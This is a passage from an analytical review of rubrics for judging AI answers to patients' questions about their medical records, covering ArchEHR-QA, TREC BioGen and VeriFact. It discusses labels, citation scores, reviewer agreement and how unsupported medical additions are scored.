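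The rubric also has no label for an answer that correctly states that the record lacks the information. If the mother's note had left out the reason for the antibiotics, the best reply would have been to say so, but a reviewer following the definitions would have had to mark it "No". This gap would matter in a hospital, where patients will ask about things nobody wrote down, but it rarely matters in ArchEHR-QA, which uses notes chosen because they could plausibly answer the questions.

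### Labelling every sentence in BioGen

The organisers of BioGen, a biomedical track at TREC, also judge whether an answer addresses the question, but then label its contents. Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2024) describe the first year in *Overview of TREC 2024 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*. Five teams submitted 30 runs, each a full set of answers to 65 health questions. The systems drew on abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, and had no patient records.

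Each question came with a short narrative about what the person wanted to know. In the narrative for "what is fbn1 mutation?", a young woman planning a family has heard that a cousin has the mutation and wants to know what health problems it might cause. This narrative adds context to a question that is too short, unlike ArchEHR-QA's restatements, which narrow a long message to one question.

Reviewers first decided whether the whole answer was acceptable, meaning that it at least partially answered the question. They then gave each assertion one of four labels. For simplicity, the organisers treated every sentence as one assertion.

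- **Required:** a complete answer needs it.
- **Borderline:** it is relevant and perhaps good to know, but not needed.
- **Unnecessary:** it gives general background, comments on missing information or tells the patient to see a doctor, which the patient has already done.
- **Inappropriate:** it may harm the patient. For example, a patient whose pain increases during physical therapy might lose confidence in the treatment after reading that therapy reduces pain.

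The organisers calculate these scores for each answer and average them over all the questions:

- Precision = required sentences ÷ all sentences
- Redundancy = unnecessary sentences ÷ all sentences
- Harmfulness = inappropriate sentences ÷ all sentences
- Completeness = groups of content that the answer covers ÷ all groups

Software pools the sentences from every team's answers to a question and sorts them into ten groups by similarity of meaning. The strictest version of completeness counts only required sentences that the evidence supports. A more lenient version counts all required sentences, and the most lenient also counts borderline ones.

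One of the 2024 questions was whether there are natural ways to prevent or treat sleep apnea. Here is an invented answer, with the labels a reviewer might give:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| Sleep apnea makes people stop breathing repeatedly during sleep. | Unnecessary |
| Losing weight often helps people who are overweight. | Required |
| Sleeping on your side can also reduce it. | Required |
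| Researchers are studying exercises for the tongue and throat. | Borderline |
| Talk to your doctor about your symptoms. | Unnecessary |

Two of the five sentences are required, so precision is 40%. Redundancy is also 40%, and harmfulness is zero. If the two required sentences fall into different clusters, completeness is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Counting the borderline sentence could raise completeness to 30%.

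Under these formulas, a system that repeated the advice about weight five times in different words could score 100% for precision and 0% for redundancy, because every sentence would count as "required". The repetition would show only in its completeness score, which would probably be 10%. Since there are always ten clusters, an answer needs at least ten required sentences to be fully complete, even if only three things are worth saying. Completeness is therefore better for comparing systems than for judging how much a particular answer left out.

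### When every answer is acceptable

In 2024, reviewers found more than 90% of the answers acceptable in 23 of the 30 runs, including nine runs where they accepted every answer. The whole-answer label was still useful for identifying weak systems, the worst of which scored 60%, but not for ranking the nine runs that scored 100%.

The same thing happened the next year, with 30 new questions and a limit of 250 words. Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, report complete expert assessments for 17 runs, and again nine had only acceptable answers. The sentence labels show how much these "perfect" runs differed:

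| Runs with 100% acceptable answers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 9 of 30 | 9 of 17 |
| Precision | 69.4–83.9% | 46.2–71.6% |
| Redundancy | 12.3–23.4% | 14.1–35.9% |
| Harmfulness | 0–1.5% | 0–4.2% |
| Completeness (all required sentences) | 20.2–46.3% | 28.7–45.0% |

Precision was lower in 2025, but the questions, the rules and the systems had all changed, so the drop doesn't show that systems got worse. Comparisons within a year are more useful. In 2024, two of the nine runs had almost the same precision, about 82%, but one covered 46.3% of the clusters and the other 20.2%. In 2025, the run with the lowest precision of the nine also had the highest completeness, so it included more of what patients needed but also more unnecessary information. Another run had an acceptable answer to every question, yet reviewers considered 4.2% of its sentences inappropriate.

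So many runs reached 100% partly because "acceptable" includes partial answers. If Soni and Demner-Fushman had merged "Yes" and "Partially" in the same way, 76.9% of their judgments would have been favourable instead of 45.5%. Keeping the labels separate made it easier to tell good systems from mediocre ones. With today's stronger models, though, "Yes" might become so common that even three labels would not be enough.

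Labelling every sentence takes more work. For 2025, the BioGen organisers had the resources to select only 30 of 41 early runs for expert review, including their own baseline, and 13 of those 30 were not fully assessed.

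## Judging whether the answer uses the evidence in the record

An answer can directly address a question and still contradict the patient's note. For the second criterion, reviewers compare the answer's claims with the note excerpt and choose "Yes", "No" or "Refutes".

Soni and Demner-Fushman give an example of each label in their guidelines. The "Yes" answer mentions the fever and stiff neck in the note and reasons from them. The "No" answer only advises the patient to consult a doctor about any symptoms, which uses nothing from the note. The "Refutes" answer suggests an urgent check for a possible heart problem, although the note records no signs of one. This answer says only that the problem "might" involve the heart, so a claim that goes against the note can be labelled "Refutes" even when it is worded cautiously.

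### When an answer fits two labels

Since one supported assertion is enough for "Yes" and one refuted assertion is enough for "Refutes", an answer can earn both. Here is an invented answer to the question about the 88-year-old mother's antibiotics, split into its four assertions:

| Assertion | Evidence in the note | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her oxygen levels were low. | Sentence 5: lower than staff wanted | Supported |
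| A chest x-ray indicated pneumonia. | Sentence 5: it indicated that she was developing pneumonia | Supported |
| Staff gave her IV antibiotics. | Sentence 6: they started them right away | Supported |
| She did not get better on them. | Sentence 6: she improved | Refuted |

The rubric's table of labels gives no order of precedence, so a reviewer could defend either label. The choice matters because the family would read in this answer that the treatment had failed, yet a "Yes" would give it the same label as an answer with no errors.

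The published examples suggest that "Refutes" should take precedence when an answer partly agrees with the note and partly contradicts it. The meningitis answer has that label in the guidelines even though parts of it agree with the note. But the students had to work this out themselves, and they may not all have reached the same conclusion.

### How often reviewers chose each label

| Label | Judgments (of 8,400) | Answers where at least two reviewers chose it (of 2,800) |
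|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6,941 (82.6%) | 2,472 (88.3%) |
| No | 844 (10.0%) | 159 (5.7%) |
| Refutes | 615 (7.3%) | 101 (3.6%) |

The other 68 answers got one vote for each label.

Most of the "Refutes" votes were lone votes, meaning that neither of the answer's other two reviewers chose that label. The 101 answers with a majority for "Refutes" received at most 303 of the 615 votes, so at least 312 were lone votes. Between 413 and 514 answers, or 15% to 18%, therefore had at least one reviewer who thought the note refuted something. Some of these reviewers were probably mistaken, and others probably caught an error that their colleagues missed. In some cases, all three may have noticed the same error and disagreed only about how to label it. The published counts aren't detailed enough to separate these explanations.

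The share of refuted answers therefore depends heavily on how researchers combine the votes. It is 3.6% with a majority vote and 14.0% with MACE, a statistical method that estimates how reliable each reviewer is.

The high share of "Yes" labels is also a poor measure of how much of the evidence the answers used. Another invented answer might read, "Staff gave her antibiotics for an infection, and she improved." The note supports all of it, so it would be labeled "Yes". It may even do well on the first criterion, since it gives a reason. But it leaves out the pneumonia, the most important finding in the excerpt. A relative who knows only about the head injury could easily conclude that the wound had become infected.

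Omissions like this were probably common. The median of the 28 systems cited about 55% of the sentences that clinicians had marked as essential, while the best cited 82.8% and the worst 14.6%. A system can use a sentence without citing it, so these figures may overstate how much the answers omitted. Still, they make it hard to conclude from 82.6% "Yes" that the answers covered the evidence well.

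### The answer about precautionary antibiotics

One system's answer to the relative described the antibiotics as "a precautionary measure to prevent potential infections following the head injury". According to the note, staff gave them because the patient was developing pneumonia. The answer then repeated the error, calling the antibiotics a strategy to reduce the risk of secondary infections. Soni and Demner-Fushman list the answer among those that reviewers rated worst for use of evidence, and also for general knowledge.

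Yet parts of the answer are true. Staff started the antibiotics promptly and watched the patient closely, and she moved to the neurology floor after she improved. Any one of these statements would be enough for a "Yes" if the rubric were read literally. The low rating shows that reviewers gave more weight to the false claim, at least in this case.

The error may have happened because the system didn't select sentence 5, the only one that mentions pneumonia. It cited sentences 2, 3, 6 and 7. In sentence 6, staff write that they started antibiotics "for this", and a reader needs sentence 5 to know what "this" means. Without sentence 5, the system would have had to guess the reason, and preventing infection after a head injury is a plausible guess. The published example doesn't include the system's intermediate steps, so this explanation is speculative.

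### Citing, stating and covering the evidence

Using evidence well involves citing the right sentence, stating correctly what it says, and including all the evidence that matters. It is easy to treat these as one skill, but a system can manage some of them and fail at the rest, as these invented answers show:

| Answer | Cites an essential sentence? | Agrees with the note? | Covers both essential sentences? | Likely label |
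|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The antibiotics treated an infected head wound. [5, 6]" | Yes | No | No | Refutes |
| "She had pneumonia. Staff gave her IV antibiotics for it, and she improved. [3]" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Staff started IV antibiotics right away, and she improved. [6]" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The evidence label distinguishes the first answer from the others, but not the others from each other, even though their faults differ. A relative who followed the second answer's citation to check it would find a sentence about brain swelling, while the third answer never says what the antibiotics were for.

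Citation scores have a different weakness, as they can miss false claims. They measure precision, the share of cited sentences that are essential, and recall, the share of essential sentences that the answer cites. The answer about precautionary antibiotics cites four sentences, one of which is essential, so its precision is 25%. It cites one of the two essential sentences, so its recall is 50%. The usual combined score, called F1, is 33%. Failing to cite sentence 5 lowered this score, but the false claim did not. The Llama 4 answer that wrongly said a chest x-ray measured oxygen scored 100%.

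Nearly all the systems chose their evidence in a separate step, so Soni and Demner-Fushman think the citation score mostly measures that step rather than the text the system then wrote. They warn against treating a high score as proof that a system used the evidence well.

Even an answer that reviewers rated among the best on all three criteria has a doubtful citation. The system that wrote it cited sentence 5 for the claim that untreated pneumonia could have led to complications. The claim is reasonable, but sentence 5 doesn't contain it. A reviewer who gives the whole answer a single evidence label can't record this problem.

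### Labelling each citation in BioGen

In BioGen, the TREC track on biomedical questions, reviewers check every citation separately. They compare the sentence in the answer with the research abstract it cites and choose one of four labels, which Gupta and colleagues define in the 2024 overview:

- **Supports:** at least one sentence in the abstract agrees with the answer's sentence, and none contradicts it.
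- **Contradicts:** at least one sentence in the abstract disagrees with it or states the opposite.
- **Neutral:** the abstract is on the right topic but neither confirms nor undermines the sentence.
- **Not relevant:** the abstract has nothing to do with the sentence.

Under the definition of "Supports", an abstract that contains both supporting and contradicting sentences cannot count as support. The National Library of Medicine's rubric leaves this case open.

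The organisers turn these labels into three scores:

- Support rate = supporting citations ÷ all citations
- Contradict rate = contradicting citations ÷ all citations
- Coverage = answer sentences with at least one supporting citation ÷ all answer sentences

The table gives the median run for each year, with the lowest and highest in brackets. It leaves out two runs from 2024 that scored zero on all three, apparently because they cited nothing. The 2025 figures come from the later overview by Gupta and colleagues.

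| Score | 2024 (28 runs) | 2025 (17 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Support rate | 65% (12–80%) | 69% (23–92%) |
| Contradict rate | 2.0% (0–6.1%) | 3.2% (1.1–6.5%) |
| Coverage | 79% (5–92%) | 70% (31–88%) |

In a typical run, around a third of the citations failed to support their sentences, but very few contradicted them. Most bad citations led to an irrelevant abstract. Checking only for contradicted claims would therefore miss most of the bad citations.

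Answers that look acceptable as a whole can also have bad citations. One run from 2024 gave acceptable answers to all 65 questions, but only 11.5% of its citations supported the sentences they were attached to. Its completeness was 25.1% when the organisers counted every required sentence, and 1.4% when they counted only required sentences with supporting evidence.

Support rate and coverage can differ as well. In one run from 2025, 92% of the citations were supportive, the highest share that year, but about a quarter of the sentences had no supporting citation. A system can raise its support rate by citing only where the support is clear, so the organisers report both scores.

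This method has a weakness for questions about a patient's record, because reviewers look only at what the system cited. Suppose a reviewer checked the answer about precautionary antibiotics this way. Of the cited sentences, 3 and 7 don't mention antibiotics, 2 confirms the move to the neurology floor, and 6 confirms the prompt treatment. The reviewer would find poor support for the precautionary claim, but might never see sentence 5, which refutes it.

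In a separate 2025 task, BioGen's organisers gave systems finished answer sentences and asked them to find abstracts that supported or contradicted them. Experts then judged 244 abstracts, with an extra label for partial support. The highest precision for contradicting abstracts was only 8.3%, achieved by the organisers' own baseline. Contradictions may have been rare, since the sentences came from answers that experts had already curated.

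### Checking each claim against the whole record in VeriFact

In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check text against the rest of the patient's record, whether or not the text cited anything. They took the summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays from MIMIC-III, one of the databases behind ArchEHR-QA, and had Meta's Llama 3.1 write a new summary for each patient from the other notes. They split every summary both into sentences and into single claims, which produced 13,290 statements. The final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070.

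Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement "Supported" if the record fully supported it, "Not Supported" if the record contradicted it or supported only part of it, and "Not Addressed" if the record didn't mention it.

The last label fills a gap in the National Library of Medicine's rubric. If a system claimed that the mother was allergic to penicillin, her note excerpt would neither support nor refute this. Under the library's rubric, the claim would not affect the evidence label as long as the answer also contained a supported assertion. Reviewers would have to judge it under general knowledge, where it fits poorly because it is about her. However, "Not Supported" covers both slight exaggerations and flat contradictions, while "Refutes" separates the two.

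Two clinicians chosen at random agreed on 88.5% of single claims from the summaries that Llama wrote and on 84.7% of whole sentences from them. Agreement was lower for the summaries that hospital staff wrote, at 73.3% for claims and 66.6% for sentences. Staff had drawn on conversations and notes that the database doesn't contain, so the clinicians often could not check what the staff wrote. A sentence can also contain one supported claim and one false one but, like the four-assertion answer, it gets only one label.

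The clinicians agreed much less often about errors. Among statements that at least one clinician labelled "Not Supported", agreement was only 31% to 34%. This is partly because these statements were selected for having at least one objection, but agreement would still have been high if all three clinicians had usually objected together. A two-to-one split gives 33% agreement, because only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so such splits were probably typical. The lone "Refutes" votes in the National Library of Medicine's review show a similar pattern. Dividing answers into smaller units shows which claim reviewers disagree about, but they can still disagree about whether it is wrong.

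Chung and colleagues treated the majority label as correct. For the 478 statements on which all three clinicians disagreed, two more physicians labelled the statement, and a third joined the discussion if those two disagreed.

They built this dataset to test VeriFact, a system that does the same checking automatically. VeriFact works in three steps:

1. It splits the patient's notes into separate facts and stores them in a searchable database.
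2. For each statement in the text, it retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the tests.
3. A language model compares the statement with these facts, chooses one of the three labels and explains its choice.

In one example, Llama wrote that a patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact found nursing notes showing that staff had intubated the patient for a procedure, and labelled the claim "Not Supported". This is the same kind of error as in the antibiotics case, where the treatment was real but the reason was wrong. VeriFact could detect it because the claim still included the reason. If the software had shortened the claim to "The patient was intubated", the record would have supported it.

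On the summaries that Llama wrote, VeriFact matched the clinicians' final label for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of claims. Chung and colleagues suggest that this is better than the average clinician could do. But they compared VeriFact with the final labels and the clinicians with each other, which puts the clinicians at a disadvantage. If pairs of clinicians agree on 88.5% of claims, each clinician matches the majority of three on roughly 94%, which is higher than VeriFact's rate. For sentences, the same calculation gives about 92%, roughly level with VeriFact. This calculation somewhat favours the clinicians, since their own votes help to form the majority.

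VeriFact did worse on the summaries written by hospital staff, which contain more information from outside the database. Even after the researchers merged the two negative labels into one, it agreed with the clinicians on only about 79% of statements.

Claim-by-claim checking also depends on how the software splits the text. In one case, it turned a list of tests and findings into the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes, which such a scan cannot show. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) argue in *MedScore* that existing systems for splitting and checking text are poorly suited to medicine, because developers have usually tested them on formulaic texts about particular people or things.

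The method also treats the record as correct, although records can contain wrong diagnoses and outdated text copied forward. It can't detect omissions either, because it only checks claims the answer makes. The third invented answer in the earlier table would pass with every claim rated "Supported", even though it never mentions pneumonia.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) describes a method for finding omissions in summaries of hospital stays. Clinicians list the key facts a summary should include, and several language models vote on whether each one is there. The models' verdicts agreed closely with the majority view of seven physicians (kappa 0.81). In the antibiotics case, a reviewer with such a list would check for the pneumonia and the treatment that followed.

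### What finer review costs

The clinicians in the VeriFact study spent 1,618 hours on their labels, or about 2.4 minutes per label. They had to search a whole record, so checking a claim against a short excerpt should be faster. The speed of the physicians in the study by Bologna and colleagues is a closer comparison, although they judged answers against medical knowledge rather than a record. At that speed, 8,400 reviews would take about 560 hours for whole answers and 1,070 hours sentence by sentence. At $25 an hour, reviewing whole answers would cost about $14,000, and reviewing them sentence by sentence would cost about $27,000.

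Rating single sentences cost more, but the physicians agreed better on correctness than when they rated whole answers, with a kappa of 0.90 against 0.74. Bologna and colleagues also used the sentence ratings to judge each answer, counting it as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect. Even under this strict rule, agreement was 0.88. But the physicians considered nearly all the sentences correct, which makes agreement easier, and the VeriFact results suggest that agreement would be much lower for the sentences that matter most.

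Whether this is worth doing depends on the purpose of the review. In a rough comparison of 28 systems, errors in answers rated "Yes" matter little if every system has a similar number of them. They matter more if some systems tend to write long, mostly accurate answers with one false claim.

A reviewer can rule out "Refutes" only by checking every assertion in the answer, so much of the useful detail would take little extra work to record. The guidelines could say that "Refutes" takes precedence over "Yes" and ask reviewers to copy out the assertion that the note refutes. Reviewers could also tick off which essential sentences the answer used. Researchers would then know whether two "Refutes" votes concerned the same claim, and which "Yes" answers had left out the pneumonia.

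## Judging what the answer adds from general medical knowledge

In the antibiotics case, staff wrote that they treated the mother's pneumonia, but not why pneumonia needs treatment. A system that explains this has to draw on general knowledge. The evidence criterion doesn't cover such explanations, since an answer can get a "Yes" for one claim that agrees with the note, whether the rest of the answer is a helpful remark about pneumonia or a medical myth that the note doesn't contradict.

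Soni and Demner-Fushman made general knowledge a separate criterion. Reviewers can't judge it from the excerpt alone, so they have to know the relevant medicine or look it up.

### Supported by the record, or true

A claim can be supported by the record or medically true without being both. The first example in this table comes from the antibiotics case, and the others are invented.

| | Medically true | Medically false |
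|---|---|---|
| Supported by the record | "A chest x-ray indicated pneumonia." | "Antibiotics cured her viral cold," if a doctor had written this in the note |
| Not supported by the record | "Pneumonia can be dangerous for people in their eighties." | "Pneumonia always causes permanent lung damage." |

No one disputes that an answer should include claims like the x-ray finding and leave out the one about permanent lung damage. The claim about antibiotics for a viral cold is harder to judge because it would repeat the note correctly, but antibiotics don't work on viruses. A reviewer could reasonably choose "Yes" for evidence and "Conflicting" for general knowledge. The main dispute is over whether an answer should include true statements that the record doesn't support, such as that pneumonia is dangerous in old age.

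The table works best for general statements. No textbook could settle a claim about the mother herself, such as the invented penicillin allergy.

Researchers who study summaries call a text faithful if everything in it comes from the source, and factual if it is true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, applied this distinction to one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles. Four systems and the BBC's journalists had each summarised every article, and three people checked each summary. The paper calls a hallucination "intrinsic" if it misrepresents something in the article and "extrinsic" if it adds something to it. In one of its examples of an addition, a summary about a London mayoral election included the year 2016, which was correct but wasn't in the article.

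The journalists added information in 73.1% of their summaries. Maynez and colleagues assumed without checking that these additions were true. They did check the systems' additions, using Wikipedia and Google where the article wasn't enough, and found that over 90% were wrong. Even so, they argued that additions are acceptable if they are true and improve the summary, though they noted that researchers had reached no consensus on this. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) agreed that true additions could improve summaries, but found little work that evaluated them.

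The systems from 2020 were very weak by current standards, so their error rate is a poor guide to today's models. But the checking method would be hard to apply to medical records, because a web search can confirm the year of an election or the dangers of pneumonia but not whether a particular patient has had pneumonia before.

### How often reviewers found added knowledge

In the guidelines' example of a "Yes", the answer explains that children often recover from viral illnesses within 7 to 10 days, especially with rest and fluids. In the example of a "No", the answer only restates a patient's fever and sore throat. The example of incorrect knowledge is a claim that people with viral meningitis quite often become infectious again several weeks after recovering.

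Under the rubric, a remark earns a "Yes" if it is "in line with or neutral to the question", so it can pass without helping anyone. If a system told the mother's family that pneumonia kills many old people every year, the remark would be true and on topic and would earn a "Yes", but it might only frighten them. The rubric also has no rule for an answer that adds one sound statement and one false one.

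The guidelines also leave unclear what counts as adding knowledge. One reason they give for their doubtful "No" for the meningitis answer is that it doesn't mention clinical guidelines, recovery timelines or data from medical studies. A student could conclude that only formal information of this kind counts, not everyday medical remarks.

| Label | Judgments (of 8,400) | Answers where at least two reviewers chose it (of 2,800) |
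|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2,291 (27.3%) | 583 (20.8%) |
| No | 5,790 (68.9%) | 2,087 (74.5%) |
| Conflicting | 319 (3.8%) | 40 (1.4%) |

The other 90 answers got one vote for each label.

The high share of "No" is unsurprising because the systems were limited to 75 words and had to cite the note. Reviewers clearly had different thresholds, since the published totals imply that more than half of the answers got at least one "Yes" but only about a fifth got two or more.

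The 3.8% for "Conflicting" is low partly because most answers had no added knowledge that could be wrong. In 319 (12%) of the 2,610 judgments where a reviewer found added knowledge, the reviewer considered it contradictory or incorrect. The same calculation gives 6% with majority labels and 19% with the statistical method MACE. So when these systems from 2025 added knowledge, it was wrong often enough to matter. However, some of these errors may have been made-up claims about the patient, since the label "Conflicting" includes hallucinations.

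### The risks of adding knowledge

The most basic problem is that readers can't check added general medical knowledge against the record. For example, they can confirm from sentence 5 of the record that the mother had pneumonia, but not that pneumonia is dangerous.

Even when the system provides a source, the reader may be unable to tell which details come from it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 language models 222 made-up questions about heart disease and diabetes, together with sections of clinical guidelines. The models had to back up every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 provided exact quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but these fully supported only 37.1%. Usually the quotation supported only part of a claim, and the model had added a detail. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended that a woman take low-dose aspirin from the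 12th week of pregnancy. The quotation included the recommendation to take aspirin but not when to start.

Zhang and colleagues then had a language model search the guideline sections for the missing support. This raised the share of supported claims to 85.1%, so Claude had usually read a source for the extra detail without quoting it. That is better than inventing the detail, but a reader who sees only the quotation can't tell which happened. The study used guidelines instead of patient records. In an answer based on patient records, an unsupported detail could be about the reader's own treatment.

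Something generally true may also be false for a particular patient. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example based on an invented hospital note. A woman with heart failure and pneumonia started a five-day course of antibiotics and went home on the fifth day. A summary of her stay, generated by a version of Llama 2, included an instruction to continue the antibiotics. Many patients with pneumonia do have to finish their antibiotics at home, but her course was due to end in hospital. The summary also included an instruction to increase her diabetes drug, metformin, to 1,000 mg twice a day. The note contained a suggestion to increase it, but no dose.

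The answer about precautionary antibiotics has a similar fault. Doctors sometimes give preventive antibiotics after a head injury, for instance when an object has pierced the skull, but the system wrongly presented prevention as the reason in the mother's case. The answer's low ratings for both evidence and general knowledge suggest that it lost points twice for one false claim.

Fluent background can also hide missing evidence. Consider an invented answer to the relative: "Older people can develop infections in hospital. Doctors give antibiotics promptly because these infections can quickly become serious." This is true and sounds like an explanation, but it doesn't mention the pneumonia. It would earn a "Yes" for general knowledge, so reviewers would have to notice under the other two criteria that it doesn't tell the family what was wrong with her. With a limit of 75 words, each sentence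 of background also leaves less room for details from the note.

Finally, readers may think that a general remark describes their own case. Suppose a system wrote, "After a head injury, people can get pneumonia from inhaling food or saliva." The relative might well conclude that this had happened to the mother, perhaps because somebody fed her carelessly, even though the staff wrote nothing about how she got pneumonia. Citations make such misunderstandings more likely because, as Zhang and colleagues note, readers often treat a citation as proof.

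### Why patients may need the explanation anyway

Answers that only restated the record would avoid all these risks, but they would often be of little use. In the dataset paper's ruptured aneurysm case, for example, someone took their 59-year-old father to the emergency room, where an ultrasound revealed an aneurysm, a bulge in the aorta, the body's largest artery. Surgeons repaired it with an artificial tube, and he spent a month in hospital. His child asks, "why did they do this surgery?????"

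According to the note, the patient needed an emergency repair because his aneurysm had ruptured. A doctor would understand this immediately, but a relative might not know what happens if a rupture isn't repaired. The clinician who wrote the reference answer explained that a ruptured aneurysm "needs to be repaired immediately or the patient will die". This is probably the most useful sentence in the answer, even though it has no citation and the note doesn't contain this information.

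The clinician's other additions are weaker. One sentence, also uncited, says that an aortic aneurysm is a very serious diagnosis and that repair surgery can't wait. This is true of a ruptured aneurysm, but doctors often monitor small, intact ones for years, so a strict reviewer could label the statement "Conflicting". The clinician then argues that the operation was "absolutely necessary" because the patient's heart stopped twice during it. That sentence cites the note, which does record the cardiac arrests, but they show how dangerous his condition or the operation was, not why he needed it. A reviewer who deleted every uncited sentence would remove the explanation that the rupture was fatal but keep this poor argument.

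Soni and Demner-Fushman warn in the table containing this answer that some of its sentences may be unsupported. Demner-Fushman later reviewed the clinicians' answers, keeping 81.3% of their words overall, and the published example still includes the sentence about dying. So a clinician explained the danger to the family even under instructions to keep to the record.

### The best-rated answer to the antibiotics question

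The answer with the doubtful citation of sentence 5, which reviewers rated among the best on all three criteria, has four sentences:

| What the system wrote | Cited sentence | Is it in the note? |
|---|---|---|
| She received antibiotics because she developed pneumonia, which showed on a chest x-ray | 5 | Yes |
| The pneumonia worried the healthcare team because it could have led to complications if left untreated | 5 | No |
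| Staff started antibiotics immediately to treat it | 6 | Yes |
| She improved | 6 | Yes |

The reviewers rewarded the general knowledge in the second sentence, that untreated pneumonia can lead to complications. This is also the part of the answer closest to the relative's question, which was whether the antibiotics were necessary. The danger of leaving pneumonia untreated is a good reason to think they were.

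But the citation makes a general remark look like something from the patient's record. The system also added that the pneumonia was "a concern for the healthcare team". This is a reasonable guess, since the staff acted quickly, but nobody wrote it down. It is not general knowledge either, because it concerns what particular people thought about a particular patient.

The rubric has no label for either fault. Citation scores miss the problem too, since the answer cites exactly the two essential sentences.

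The system could have avoided both faults by writing, "Doctors treat pneumonia promptly because it can lead to serious complications," without a citation. The family would get the same explanation, and nobody would mistake it for a finding. But a reviewer following the rubric would give the two versions the same labels, so developers would have no reason to prefer the better one.

### The effect of giving correct additions a point

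To rank the systems, Soni and Demner-Fushman gave each general-knowledge label of "Yes" 1 point, "No" 0 points and "Conflicting" −1 point. In one of their two ranking methods, they added the points from all three reviewers, so a system that answers 100 cases can have a total from −300 to 300.

Consider two invented systems, and assume for simplicity that the three reviewers always agree:

| | Answers with sound additions | Answers with no additions | Answers with false additions | Score |
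|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| System B | 60 | 20 | 20 | 120 |

System A adds no general medical knowledge, so it makes no errors of that kind. System B scores much higher, even though one in five of its answers adds false information.

Something like this could have happened in the actual review. The 28 systems received 2,291 "Yes" labels and 319 "Conflicting" labels, for a total of 1,972 points, or an average of about 70 per system. A system that kept strictly to the notes would have scored zero. The ranking on this criterion therefore partly measures how much a system adds.

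That is defensible if the aim is to find systems that explain things to patients, but it is a poor way to find the safest system. To judge safety, researchers could deduct points for false additions and give none for sound ones, which would leave System A at 0 and System B at −60. They could also report separately how often a system adds knowledge and how often its additions are wrong. System B adds something in 80% of its answers, and a quarter of those additions are false. A hospital choosing a system would learn more from these two figures than from a score of 120.

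### How other protocols treat correct additions

An answer may state, without a citation, that untreated pneumonia can lead to complications. The review protocol determines whether this counts as a strength or a fault.

The rules of the 2026 ArchEHR-QA shared task did not allow answers to add general medical knowledge. Majeedi and colleagues, who took part, describe the task as writing an answer "using only information from the notes". This rule suits a test of whether systems can find and restate evidence, because people or software can check every sentence against the note. But the organisers scored answers by their similarity to the clinicians' answers, which sometimes include general knowledge. A system that followed the rule could therefore lose points for leaving out an explanation that the clinician had added.

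*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a study of how notes written with AI affect the language models that later read them, is just as strict. It instructs a language model to check claims against a clinician's summary without using outside medical knowledge. The model must label a claim "not addressed" if the summary doesn't mention it, even if it is plausible, and "contradicted" if the claim presents a possible finding as certain. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI drafts of hospital summaries, whose clinical details need good support in the patient's earlier notes. Strict rules make sense for text that will become part of the record, because a doctor who later reads about complications in a patient's chart may assume that the patient had them.

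Under the rules that Gupta and colleagues describe, BioGen's reviewers might label the remark "unnecessary". All of BioGen's answers consist of general knowledge, so reviewers use the label to separate textbook background from what the person asking needs. If the person had asked why pneumonia needs treatment, reviewers could label the same remark "required". This approach suits short answers to focused questions, but reviewers need to know quite precisely what the person wants.

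The remark would not count as an error under the guidelines by Hegselmann and colleagues. Their reviewers mark every unsupported or wrong phrase in a summary for patients, but do not mark general medical knowledge or common advice such as "Please take your medications as prescribed". They would still mark false general knowledge, for example if a summary told a patient who had just had a seizure to continue driving. This exception for general knowledge suits discharge summaries, where patients expect some standard advice.

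The researchers had to keep clarifying the exemption. If the note mentions a drug-eluting stent (a small tube that releases medicine into an artery), the summary can add that the patient should expect to take two blood-thinning drugs, because any doctor would know this. If the note gives a common daily dose of the blood thinner Plavix, the summary can add "daily". Both additions are usually right, but they are instructions to a particular patient about what to take, and a patient with a high risk of bleeding might need a different plan. By contrast, the summary cannot name the "Neuro Epilepsy Service" as the department that read a brain-wave test unless the note does, although "Neurology" is acceptable. A wrong department name would probably do much less harm than a wrong instruction about blood thinners.

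*Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) is the most lenient. Its instructions for rating faithfulness count established medical knowledge as "secondary support", after the reference text. An answer gets the top score of 5 if each statement is supported by one or the other. This works if the main worry is false information. But an answer containing only correct textbook facts could get a 5 while ignoring the patient, which defeats the purpose of rating faithfulness separately from truth.

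For questions about a patient's own record, it seems best for reviewers to accept general remarks that are true and help answer the question, but to object if the system cites the note as their source or words them as facts about the patient. Reviewers would then accept the explanation of why a ruptured aneurysm needs surgery, but object to the misplaced citation in the best-rated antibiotics answer.

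### Measuring unsupported additions

Counting reasonable medical inferences as errors can raise the measured error rate several times over. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, used a language model to write notes from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. Another model then checked every claim in the notes. When it had to reject anything not said outright in the conversation, it marked an average of 35.2% of the claims as hallucinated. When it could accept reasonable medical inferences, the figure fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators marked.

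In one example, a patient describes burning stomach pain and takes antacids, and the note lists a peptic ulcer as the likely cause. This is a hallucination under the strict rule but a sound inference under the lenient one. The second checker also had other advantages, including access to medical reference sources, so the new rule doesn't explain the whole drop. The similar averages don't show that the checker and the annotators objected to the same claims. The researchers work for a company, Augnito, and the lenient rule makes AI-written notes look much better.

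The lenient rule is reasonable for a draft that goes to the doctor who saw the patient, because the doctor can delete the mention of an ulcer. It is riskier for an answer that goes straight to the patient, who might think someone had diagnosed one.

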